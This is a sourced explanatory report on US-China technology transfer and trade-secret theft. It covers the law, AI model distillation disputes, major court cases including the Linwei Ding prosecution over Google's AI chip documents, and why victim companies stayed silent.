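# Intellectual property theft in US-China technology competition, and how well information security has answered it

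## How American technology reaches Chinese competitors: routes, terms and law

For decades, American companies and officials have accused Chinese firms and state bodies of taking US technology without permission by breaking into computer networks, recruiting employees who bring files with them, and pressing foreign investors to hand over know-how in return for access to the Chinese market. Beijing denies this. Since 2024, the dispute has spread to artificial intelligence and who may learn from an AI model's answers. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House's science office wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of leading US systems.

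A good deal of American technology reached China legally, through papers, sales and job offers, and lawyers disagree about whether some of the rest was legal. "Theft", the usual word in Washington for all of these transfers, is therefore too broad.

### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

Intellectual property consists of legal rights over things people invent, write or design. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2026) describes the main forms. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to exploit an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the inventor must disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Copyright arises as soon as someone fixes an original work, including computer code, in a lasting form. It stops others from copying the expression but lets them use the underlying idea or method.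 A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as a formula, a manufacturing process or source code. It requires no application and has no expiry date.

Most of the US-China dispute over advanced technology concerns trade secrets, because these cover what a competitor cannot learn from a published American patent, such as process temperatures and tolerances, lists of failed trials, and code. Counterfeit handbags and pirated films are a real grievance too, but their makers have to sell them openly, where the owner can see them, while the owner of a process recipe may never learn that a rival has it. The damage can also be permanent, since a trade secret ceases to exist once the information becomes generally known, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) *Trade secret policy*.

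The requirement of "reasonable steps" makes the owner's security part of the legal test, but the bar is modest. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites an appeals court that thought a jury could find Goodyear's precautions at a tyre factory sufficient: a fence, a checkpoint, advance permission for visitors, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs. Such precautions would do little to slow an intelligence service.

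### The routes

A Chinese company can lawfully acquire American technology by reading published research, licensing the technology, buying the product or the firm that makes it, or hiring the people who know how it works. Hiring can become unlawful when the new employee brings along a former employer's files or breaks a promise of confidentiality. The USPTO's *Trade secrets* describes a doctrine under which some US courts will even bar a person from joining a competitor, on the ground that the new job makes disclosure inevitable.

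Reverse engineering means taking a product apart, or studying its behaviour, to work out how it was made. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) expressly exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) lists reverse engineering as an illegal transfer, which is wrong under US trade secret law. A reverse engineer may still infringe a patent or break a licence.

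Forced technology transfer means requiring foreign firms to share technology with local partners or authorities as a condition of entering a market. The main dispute is whether such transfers are really forced. China argues that they are not, because a foreign firm can walk away. Huang and Smith (2019), in *China's Record on Intellectual Property Rights Is Getting Better and Better*, think critics exaggerate the problem, but they acknowledge that many foreign firms feel the size of the market gives Chinese partners excessive bargaining power. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* adds that firms have often made the trade willingly and frequently got little for it. A company that signs such a deal has consented, at least on paper, so it will struggle to prove misappropriation in an American court.

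The criminal routes involve insiders and hackers. An insider is an employee or contractor who copies information they can access through their job, while a hacker gets in from outside. Either may exfiltrate data, which means copying it out of a protected system without permission.

Hannas and Chang, working largely from Chinese-language sources at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, add a category they call "extralegal". It covers talent-recruitment programmes, technology transfer centres and overseas professional associations. Outsiders rarely examine their dealings, so nobody can say whether a given transfer was lawful. In 2019, before anyone had accused a Chinese laboratory of copying a chatbot, Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices bringing AI technology to China were not illegal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, went unmonitored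 outside China. Their judgement is still a useful corrective to accounts that attribute all such transfers to espionage.

Language-model technology can reach Chinese competitors by several routes at once. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, for anyone to use. *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (Hannas, 2023) lists Amazon, Dell, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the American companies that had meanwhile been running research centres in China. It also reports that more than a hundred participants in the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment scheme, supported the country's AI programmes, chiefly from the United States and Europe. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems. American developers now say that Chinese rivals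 train their models on answers from American ones. A Chinese language model could owe something to each of these routes and a great deal to its makers' own research, and no outsider could work out how much each contributed.

### What an AI company has to lose

An AI developer holds several things a competitor would like, and they differ in what they are good for.

| Asset | What a rival gains | What the rival still needs |
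|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers a trained model consists of | A working copy at once, without the cost of training; freedom to adapt it and remove its safeguards | Chips to run it; the knowledge to build its successor |
| Source code | Working software for training and running models; months of engineering saved | Data, chips and people who understand the code |
| Training methods | Recipes that work and warnings about those that failed; a benefit to every later model | Chips and data to apply them |
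| Training data | Material that is slow to clean or expensive to commission from experts | A training method and the chips to use it |
| Model outputs | Worked examples from which to train another model | A model of its own to train; anything the answers do not reveal |

Weights are the most complete thing a competitor can steal, because anyone with a copy can run the model. They are stored in very large files, so defenders know what to guard, and RAND, a research institute, has built its five-step security scale (SL1 to SL5) around them. Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer can remember the important part and explain it in conversation, which network controls can't detect. Over several years, a good method may be worth more to a capable rival than one set of weights, which loses value as soon as a better model appears.

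A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Its outputs are unusual because its developer makes money by selling them to strangers, who pay to have their questions answered, so it cannot simply keep them secret.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train a different one.

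Suppose a developer's model is bad at working out times. The developer asks a stronger model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The stronger model answers that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 16:15. The developer stores the question with the answer, then does the same with thousands of other questions about trains, films and shifts.

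The developer then trains the student model to predict the teacher's answer to each stored question, one word at a time. If the student gives the teacher's actual next word a probability of only 0.2, the training program calculates the error as the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it. When the probability reaches 0.8, the error is 0.22. After enough rounds, the developer tests the student on a question that was not in the set, such as when a film ends if it starts at 19:50 and runs for 85 minutes. A student that has learned the method, and not just the stored answers, will produce 21:15.

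The teacher's step-by-step working, which developers call a reasoning trace, is more valuable as training material than the bare "16:15" because it shows the student how to reach the answer. The developer never accessed the teacher's weights or source code, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* stresses. Everything came through the API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model that stays on its own developer's servers.

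Distillation is common and often lawful; companies distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the original model's terms of service or access rules. American companies call this an "attack", which implies that it is illegal, though the legal question has not yet been argued.

### The law in brief

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in two forms. Economic espionage is theft meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it substantially controls, and carries up to 15 years in prison and fines of up to $5 million for an individual. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years. A prosecutor who cannot prove a link to the Chinese state can therefore still charge an engineer who took files for a private Chinese company, if the engineer knew or intended that the theft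 would harm the owner. The government does not have to prove that harm followed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, and it applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American national or someone took a step towards the crime in the United States.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets victims of trade secret theft sue in federal court. They can seek damages, which a court may double, and an order to stop using the secret. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have the material seized before trial. Many recent awards in trade secret cases have exceeded $100 million, according to Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret*. Collecting is harder when the defendant's staff and assets are all in China, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that criminal charges against people in China are often unenforceable.

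Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers. OpenAI's terms forbid using API outputs to develop competing models, according to CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge*. A customer who breaks them risks a closed account or a lawsuit, but not prison unless the conduct also breaks a statute.

These rules fit distillation poorly. Copyright offers little help because model weights and outputs usually do not count as "original works", as Guan observes in a 2025 presentation. Trade secret law protects weights, code and data that a company keeps private, but paying customers receive the outputs openly. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim, and warns that the concept of "theft" has no limit if it covers every breach of terms.

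There is a reasonable argument that distillation can misappropriate a trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the theory that the secret is the model's whole body of learned behaviour, which its owner chose to offer only through controlled access. On this theory, extracting that behaviour goes beyond buying a product and taking it apart. Using false accounts strengthens the case, because the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. But a court would still have to accept that the extracted behaviour was a secret. For now, the manner of access matters most. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) likewise says the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

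### China's position

The Chinese government says that it protects intellectual property and that China's progress came from its own effort and voluntary cooperation. *China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations*, a 2019 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, called the accusation of theft a fabrication and said that the country's achievements "were earned through self-reliance and hard work". The office's 2025 successor to that paper, *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations*, points to a 2019 law that bars officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer, and to 2020 changes in the criminal law on business secrets. It also says that the transfers Washington calls forced are made under voluntary contracts.

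China's government takes the same position on AI. In April, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington spoke of progress through "cooperation and healthy competition". In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusation of distilling American models lacked any evidence, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

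China does have laws against forced technology transfer, but a statute against administrative pressure does not cover a hint from a joint-venture partner. Chinese companies do pay for foreign technology, but the 2025 white paper's claim that royalty payments to the United States "have increased steadily" fits poorly with the figures beside it, which fall from $9.17 billion in 2019 to $7.10 billion in 2023. Huang and Smith give the most sympathetic version of China's case, arguing that most of the channels are legitimate and that the United States industrialised partly by copying British looms and gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891. That history is a reason to expect copying from a country that is catching up, but it does not show that any particular accusation is false.

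### Three questions and the evidence for them

Three questions remain: how much Chinese firms and agencies took and what it was worth, why American companies and agencies tolerated it, and whether the measures now used to protect AI models and training data work.

No single kind of evidence can show how much American technology Chinese competitors steal or how well security measures prevent it. Prosecutors bring the cases they can prove, and they need not show actual injury, so even many convictions don't establish the total loss. Executives know why their firms kept quiet, but if they still have Chinese customers, that may influence their testimony. Economists who estimate losses from trade or patent statistics have to separate theft from hiring, licensing and independent invention, which can look much the same in the data. An AI company can count suspicious requests on its own service,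 but it cannot see what the customer did with the answers, and it has a commercial interest in the finding. Researchers can test a defence against a student model they train themselves, but a determined competitor would have more money, accounts and patience. The public knows only of breaches that somebody detected and disclosed, so the lack of a reported theft of frontier model weights is weak evidence that nobody has taken any.

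## Court cases and criminal investigations

Court records give the most detailed accounts of how particular thefts worked, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Their reliability depends on how far the case got. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, a guilty plea records what the defendant admits, and a settlement usually leaves the facts unresolved. Some of the best-known Chinese cases never got past an indictment, and two of the largest ended without a conviction of the main Chinese company involved, one in 2024 and the other in 2026.

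### Cisco and Motorola

In January 2003 Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, sued Huawei in a federal court in Texas. Cisco alleged that Huawei had copied source code from its routers' operating system, as well as the commands engineers type to control the routers and passages of the manuals. Huawei conceded that its products had contained some Cisco code and said it had removed it. The judge granted a limited injunction, and Cisco dropped the suit in July 2004 after Huawei agreed to change its code, commands and manuals. No court ruled on whether Huawei had stolen anything. In 2012 Cisco's general counsel published an extract from an expert's comparison of the two companies' code. The expert had concluded, from matching comments and spacing, that someone had copied Cisco's files electronically. These matches are good evidence of copying in the part the expert compared, but they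 don't show how Huawei got the files. Cisco kept growing, and Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment for many reasons besides any copying from Cisco.

Motorola's case against Hytera, a radio manufacturer in Shenzhen, reached a jury verdict. In 2008 Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who took thousands of confidential documents and source code files with them. Two years later it launched digital radios that a federal appeals court called functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. Motorola did not sue until 2017. A Chicago jury awarded it $764.6 million in 2020, which a judge later reduced. In 2024 the appeals court upheld about $407 million in trade secret damages and sent the copyright damages back for recalculation. Hytera pleaded guilty to a related criminal conspiracy in January 2025. Motorola remained a leading seller of such radios,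 but it competed against products based on its own designs for most of a decade before a jury heard the case.

### DuPont's white pigment

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in paint, plastics and paper. DuPont, then the world's largest producer, made it by the chloride route, a clean and efficient process that the company refused to sell or license to Chinese companies. The Chinese government publicly made the process a priority in the 1990s, according to the indictment summarised by Collins (2025) for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*. Walter Liew, a California businessman, learned of this priority from Chinese officials, according to trial evidence described by the US Department of Justice.

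Prosecutors said that Liew recruited former DuPont employees and sold what they knew to Pangang, a state-owned steel and titanium group. The contracts, signed between 1998 and 2011, were worth roughly $28 million, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Liew's lawyer said that his client had only publicly available information, the Taipei Times (2012) reported. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence.

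Pangang, the buyer, was the first Chinese state-owned enterprise that American prosecutors charged with economic espionage, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft Offers Lessons* (2012) noted. Its lawyers spent years arguing that it had not been properly served with a summons, then argued in two appeals that a state company was immune from prosecution. They lost both. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and on 13 July the government dropped all charges and cannot bring them again.

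Prosecutors gave no reason for dismissing the case against Pangang. They had disclosed some FBI interview notes late, after saying the notes did not exist. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), the lawyer David Ryan called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but warned against assuming that the notes caused the dismissal. So a court established that Liew stole DuPont's secrets intending to sell them to a Chinese buyer, but no jury decided whether Pangang was guilty. DuPont moved the pigment business into a separate company, Chemours, in 2015, and it is hard to tell how many sales the business had lost to the leak by then.

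### American Superconductor

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, made the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Sinovel, then China's largest turbine maker, accounted for more than two-thirds of the company's revenue. American Superconductor was aware of the risk of theft, so it kept its source code from Sinovel and supplied only a protected version of the software.

Sinovel got around the protection by recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, with a contract worth more than $1 million. In March 2011 he downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin and adapted it for Sinovel's turbines. The same month, Sinovel began refusing deliveries it had ordered. American Superconductor discovered the reason in June, when its technicians in China found a Sinovel turbine running software that it had never released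 to Sinovel.

An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic later that year. In the United States, prosecutors charged Sinovel in 2013, and a Wisconsin jury convicted it in January 2018. The judge found that the theft had cost American Superconductor more than $550 million. Sinovel paid a $1.5 million fine and agreed to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million, about a tenth of that loss. According to the Justice Department, American Superconductor had by then lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, and over $1 billion in shareholder value. This case links theft to a company's decline more directly than any other here, because the same customer took the code and cancelled the orders.

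### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron, an American manufacturer, is one of three companies that dominate the computer memory market. In 2015 and 2016 several of its employees in Taiwan moved to UMC, a Taiwanese chip company, and at least one took hundreds of files with him. UMC had agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-funded Chinese company that was building a factory costing more than $5 billion.

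Micron sued Jinhua and UMC in 2017. They countersued in China, where a court temporarily barred Micron from selling some of its products. In the autumn of 2018, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Jinhua and the Justice Department brought criminal charges. The export restrictions had more effect than the charges, because Jinhua could not equip its factory without American tools, and its plans for mass production stalled.

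UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million in a deal in which prosecutors dropped the espionage charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*. UMC also agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, but in February 2024 a federal judge, sitting without a jury, found Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had not proved their case. Micron had already settled with both companies, and its business was largely unharmed. The acquittal does not establish that Jinhua was innocent, but it is wrong to list the company as a proven thief.

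### Hackers and spies on the state's payroll

In these commercial cases, prosecutors had to infer from ownership, funding or policy documents what the Chinese state wanted. In May 2014 they accused the state's own employees, when a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese military, on charges of breaking into the computers of Westinghouse, US Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, the American arm of the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, and a steelworkers' union.

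Prosecutors alleged that the hackers stole designs for pipes in Westinghouse's nuclear plants while the company was building reactors with a Chinese state-owned partner. They also allegedly took SolarWorld's cost figures and its lawyers' messages during a trade dispute with Chinese competitors. SolarWorld's American business later failed under pressure from cheap imports, but nobody has separated the effect of the hacking from the effect of the low prices. Beijing called the charges fabricated, and none of the five defendants has stood trial.

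Xu Yanjun, of the Ministry of State Security, is the only Chinese intelligence officer an American court has tried for stealing commercial technology. He tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation to obtain the company's methods for making jet-engine fan blades from composite materials. GE noticed and worked with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to Brussels to meet the engineer in 2018. A jury in Ohio convicted him of economic espionage in 2021, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. His case shows that prosecutors can prove a state directed the spying when they have the officer in custody and his messages as evidence.

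### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

The fullest public account of a theft from an AI company comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding wrote software that helped graphics chips run machine-learning tasks efficiently, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's data centres.

The secrets concerned the machines that train AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems of graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card, but no model weights. A rival with these documents would still have needed chips, a factory to make any new designs, and a model of its own to train.

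Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. The Wire China, which followed the trial, dates the first batch of 129 files to 21 May 2022. That month he also took a video call from Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, who was looking for a chief technology officer. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

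In August, Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal library and whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". That is a fair rough summary of trade secret law, but Ding was still at Google and already had hundreds of its documents in his own account.

Counts of what Linwei Ding took vary because prosecutors kept finding more. The US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleged more than 500 files. A year later the department put the number above 1,000. By the trial the total was more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors claimed 105 documents, or 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

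Rongshu's attempts to raise money failed. One investor complained that the pitch lacked technical detail. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large clusters of AI chips. To get it into MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds start-ups, he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee. Prosecutors said he had set up the referee's email account himself and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the planned call. In November he pitched to investors in Beijing, promising on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

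#### Why Google's controls missed it

According to the indictment, Google restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged transfers to outside storage, limited network access from China, and had a system to raise an alert if an employee's badge and laptop appeared in different places. Ding got past these measures with methods that required no special skill.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at trial that pasting text into Notes removed the labels that the company's monitoring software looked for, such as a document's author and the folder it came from. The volume of data was also a problem, since the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. While Ding was in China, he had an intern swipe his badge at the office. His laptop's network address should have revealed that he was elsewhere, but nobody at Google acted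 on the mismatch.

Google caught one later upload, of 66 files, in early December 2023. An investigator called Ding, who was in China at the time, and asked whether he was planning to leave. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, somebody outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch. Investigators then went back through Ding's activity and found the uploads he had been making since May 2022.

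The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft, since the evidence had been in its logs for 19 months. A full search of one employee's uploads on 8 December would have helped much more than buying more logging.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

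#### Verdict, reversal and sentence

At trial in January 2026, prosecutors matched the engineer's uploads to his business plans. They said he copied more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. Their experts testified that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The defence replied that he had taken notes for his own career. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading. Steve Novak, a defence expert, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

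The jury took about three hours to convict Ding, a former Google engineer, on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

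Ding copied most of the files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. In November and December 2023, he held talks with a state-owned company in Shanghai and applied to a government talent programme, writing in his application of helping China build world-class computing power. This timing was awkward for the prosecution because the talks and the application were weaker evidence of what he intended when he took the files than of what he wanted by late 2023.

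On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term was far below the maximum for even one theft count. The judge also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

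The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October, before the appeals were resolved, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus investment vehicles under a 2023 law on trade secret theft. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The choice of MiraclePlus is odd because prosecutors had described it at trial as one of the parties Ding deceived. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary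 measures" in response.

There is no public sign that Google lost a customer or a sale. It still rents its chips to other AI companies, including Anthropic.

### Other recent chip cases

Two cases from 2025 resemble Ding's in method. In July, Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft for copying more than 3,600 files from his employer, including designs for infrared sensors that detect missile launches. He had earlier applied to Chinese talent programmes, but he did not admit to passing the files to China.

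In December, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, China's leading memory manufacturer. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which software that monitors uploads could not have detected. American chip companies are also vulnerable to this kind of copying.

### What recurs

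In the commercial cases that reached a verdict or a plea, the decisive step was usually hiring an insider, though hacking gets much of the attention. The insider already understood the technology and often had permission to access it, and the buyer offered a salary, a contract or a company to run. This kind of theft is hard to stop with a firewall. The stolen files are also more useful to the buyer because the insider can explain them.

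Companies tended to discover thefts late, and often by luck. American Superconductor's technicians happened to examine a turbine that revealed the theft, and Google learned of its case from an outside tip. The court cases then took years.

| Case | Taking began | First US suit or charge | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Huawei | By 2003 | 2003 | Settlement, 2004 |
| DuPont, Liew and Pangang | By 1998 | 2011 | Liew's conviction, 2014; dismissal of charges against Pangang, 2026 |
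| Motorola and Hytera | 2008 | 2017 | Most damages upheld on appeal, 2024; guilty plea, 2025 |
| American Superconductor and Sinovel | 2011 | 2013 | Conviction and sentence, 2018 |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | 2015–16 | 2017 | UMC's guilty plea, 2020; Jinhua's acquittal, 2024 |
| Google and Ding | 2022 | 2024 | Sentence, 2026; appeals pending |

If a judgment takes seven years or more, the chip or AI system in dispute may be obsolete by then. American Superconductor lost most of its business, but Cisco, Motorola, Micron and Google are still leaders in their markets. Micron's experience suggests that speed matters more than the size of the penalty, since export restrictions stopped Jinhua within months, while the criminal case took more than five years and failed.

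Building a product also takes much more than stolen files. Sinovel could use the stolen code almost immediately because it already made the turbines that ran it. Ding had slides, a few employees and some prospective customers, and prosecutors never showed that he had built a working copy of Google's system.

### How many cases there are

CSIS's *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, the most widely quoted count, lists 224 publicly reported cases up to early 2023. Of the cases where CSIS could identify who was responsible, about half involved Chinese military or government employees. Nearly half of all cases involved hacking. The target was commercial technology in a little over half of all cases, and military secrets or information about politicians and government agencies in others.

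The CSIS figure is easy to misuse because it includes political and military spying unrelated to intellectual property, as well as some accusations that no court has tested. It also excludes espionage against American companies inside China, smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of intellectual property theft. Cisco's suit would fall into that last group.

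In January 2022, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. An investigation may find nothing, so 2,000 isn't a count of thefts, and neither is 224. Neither number shows how often theft occurs, because nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed.

### Which thefts reach a court

A theft becomes a court case only if the owner discovers it, reports it or sues, and can present enough evidence in public to win. Many victims prefer to keep quiet, and for others a verdict is not worth the secrets they would have to reveal at trial. Known cases therefore disproportionately involve large companies with good lawyers and thieves who made mistakes. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding behaved as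 others had, only more blatantly. Ding advertised Google's technology on a stage. An engineer who had privately told a friend in Beijing how the chips fit together might never have been noticed.

The sample also depends on which cases attract the attention of prosecutors and journalists. The law professor Andrew Kim studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation. He found that the Justice Department had issued press releases for about 80 per cent of defendants with Asian names, but only about half of those with Western names. A list built from public reports will reflect that difference. It will also include people the government wrongly accused, such as Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors charged him in 2015 with sharing the design of a laboratory device with China, then dropped the case after other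 scientists explained that his emails concerned a different device.

The evidence of state direction is mixed. Juries convicted Liew and Xu of economic espionage, and those verdicts deserve weight. Prosecutors also alleged a benefit to the Chinese state in the cases against Jinhua, Pangang and Ding, but did not win a lasting conviction on that charge. The Ding appeal could change this. The lack of lasting convictions does not rule out state involvement, because proof beyond reasonable doubt is a high bar and a government can encourage companies to acquire a technology without ordering any particular theft. But a Chinese employer, state funding or an application to a talent programme is not enough to show that the Chinese government directed a theft.

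## Testimony, surveys and trade investigations: why theft was tolerated

Many American companies that lost technology to Chinese intruders complained to officials in private but refused to do so in public. The fullest account is *Chinese Hacking Steals Billions; U.S. Businesses Turn A Blind Eye* (Sullivan and Schuknecht, 2019), a joint investigation by the public radio network NPR and the television programme Frontline. In dozens of interviews, officials and business representatives said hacking and theft had been an open secret for almost two decades. The reporters also approached dozens of victim companies and organisations, but none would speak on the record.

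### Victims who would not come forward

David Hickton became the federal prosecutor for western Pennsylvania in 2010, and companies soon began calling him to report suspected Chinese intruders in their networks. His investigators traced break-ins to Unit 61398 and could watch its officers start work during the American night, stop for an hour at lunchtime in Shanghai and resume in the afternoon. But when Hickton asked the companies to join a case, they refused. He eventually persuaded the five companies and the steelworkers' union that appear in the 2014 indictment, mostly, he said, because he had grown up in Pittsburgh and gone to school with many of the managers. He told reporters that he could have included hundreds or even thousands of other victims.

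Google had met the same reluctance in January 2010, when it announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems. The intruders had also attacked 34 other American companies. Adobe disclosed an attack on the same day as Google, so Sullivan and Schuknecht slightly exaggerate when they report that all 34 stayed silent. A former Google official said that when Google called to warn one of the companies, the company replied that it had been tracking the intruders for months. Google's managers wanted to publish the full list of victims, but its lawyers talked them out of it. In 2019 the reporters identified 11 of the 35 companies, and all of them declined to comment or did not reply.

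James McGregor, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought the companies should have held a joint press conference, but they would not even let business organisations like his speak for them. Michael Wessel, a member of a congressional commission on China, had been hearing complaints since about 2006 from businesses that wanted the government to act "without anyone's fingerprints being on the reasoning behind it". Wendy Cutler, a veteran American trade negotiator, remembered businesses as even more timid, saying they did not want her office to take "any strong action".

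These recollections come from people who knew by 2019 that the policy had failed, and several had an interest in how the story was told. For example, a former prosecutor looks better if his witnesses were afraid, as does a former negotiator if her constituents held her back. Some of the numbers are hard to confirm. Dmitri Alperovitch, who investigated the Google attack for a security company, said that two intrusions he uncovered the following year involved thousands of American companies. His best-known report from 2011, on a campaign he called Operation Shady RAT, identified about 70 victims worldwide, roughly 50 of them American. He may have known of many more, but he also later co-founded CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks.

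The companies' refusals to comment are stronger evidence than the recollections, because the reporters encountered the refusals first-hand, nine years after the Google attack. But the refusals are ambiguous, since a company may stay silent because it fears Beijing, because a lawyer advises it never to discuss security, or because it does not know what the intruders took.

### The Section 301 investigation

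Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's chief trade negotiator, to investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. The office opened an investigation of China in August 2017 and published its findings in March 2018.

USTR reached four conclusions. China used limits on foreign ownership and its licensing and approval procedures to press American companies into handing over technology. Its rules on technology licensing imposed worse terms on foreign owners than Chinese owners could negotiate among themselves. The state directed and financed purchases of American companies to obtain what they knew. It also conducted or supported intrusions into American commercial networks, the only one of the four practices that is theft in the ordinary sense.

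The office drew largely on a public hearing and about 70 written submissions from trade associations, companies, law firms and others, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more*. Chinese law and trade associations also submitted their views, but the final document largely disregarded them. Economists in China regarded the result as biased, and they had some reason to, because the same office gathered and judged the evidence, and it served a president who had campaigned on tariffs. But anyone could check the ownership limits and licensing rules, because the Chinese government had published them.

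The evidence of pressure applied in private was much weaker. USTR found that officials usually made the demand orally, and according to several submissions, companies were reluctant to describe it because Chinese officials retaliate against critics. The lack of written records is equally consistent with officials hiding coercion and with a Chinese partner driving a hard bargain without any official having said anything.

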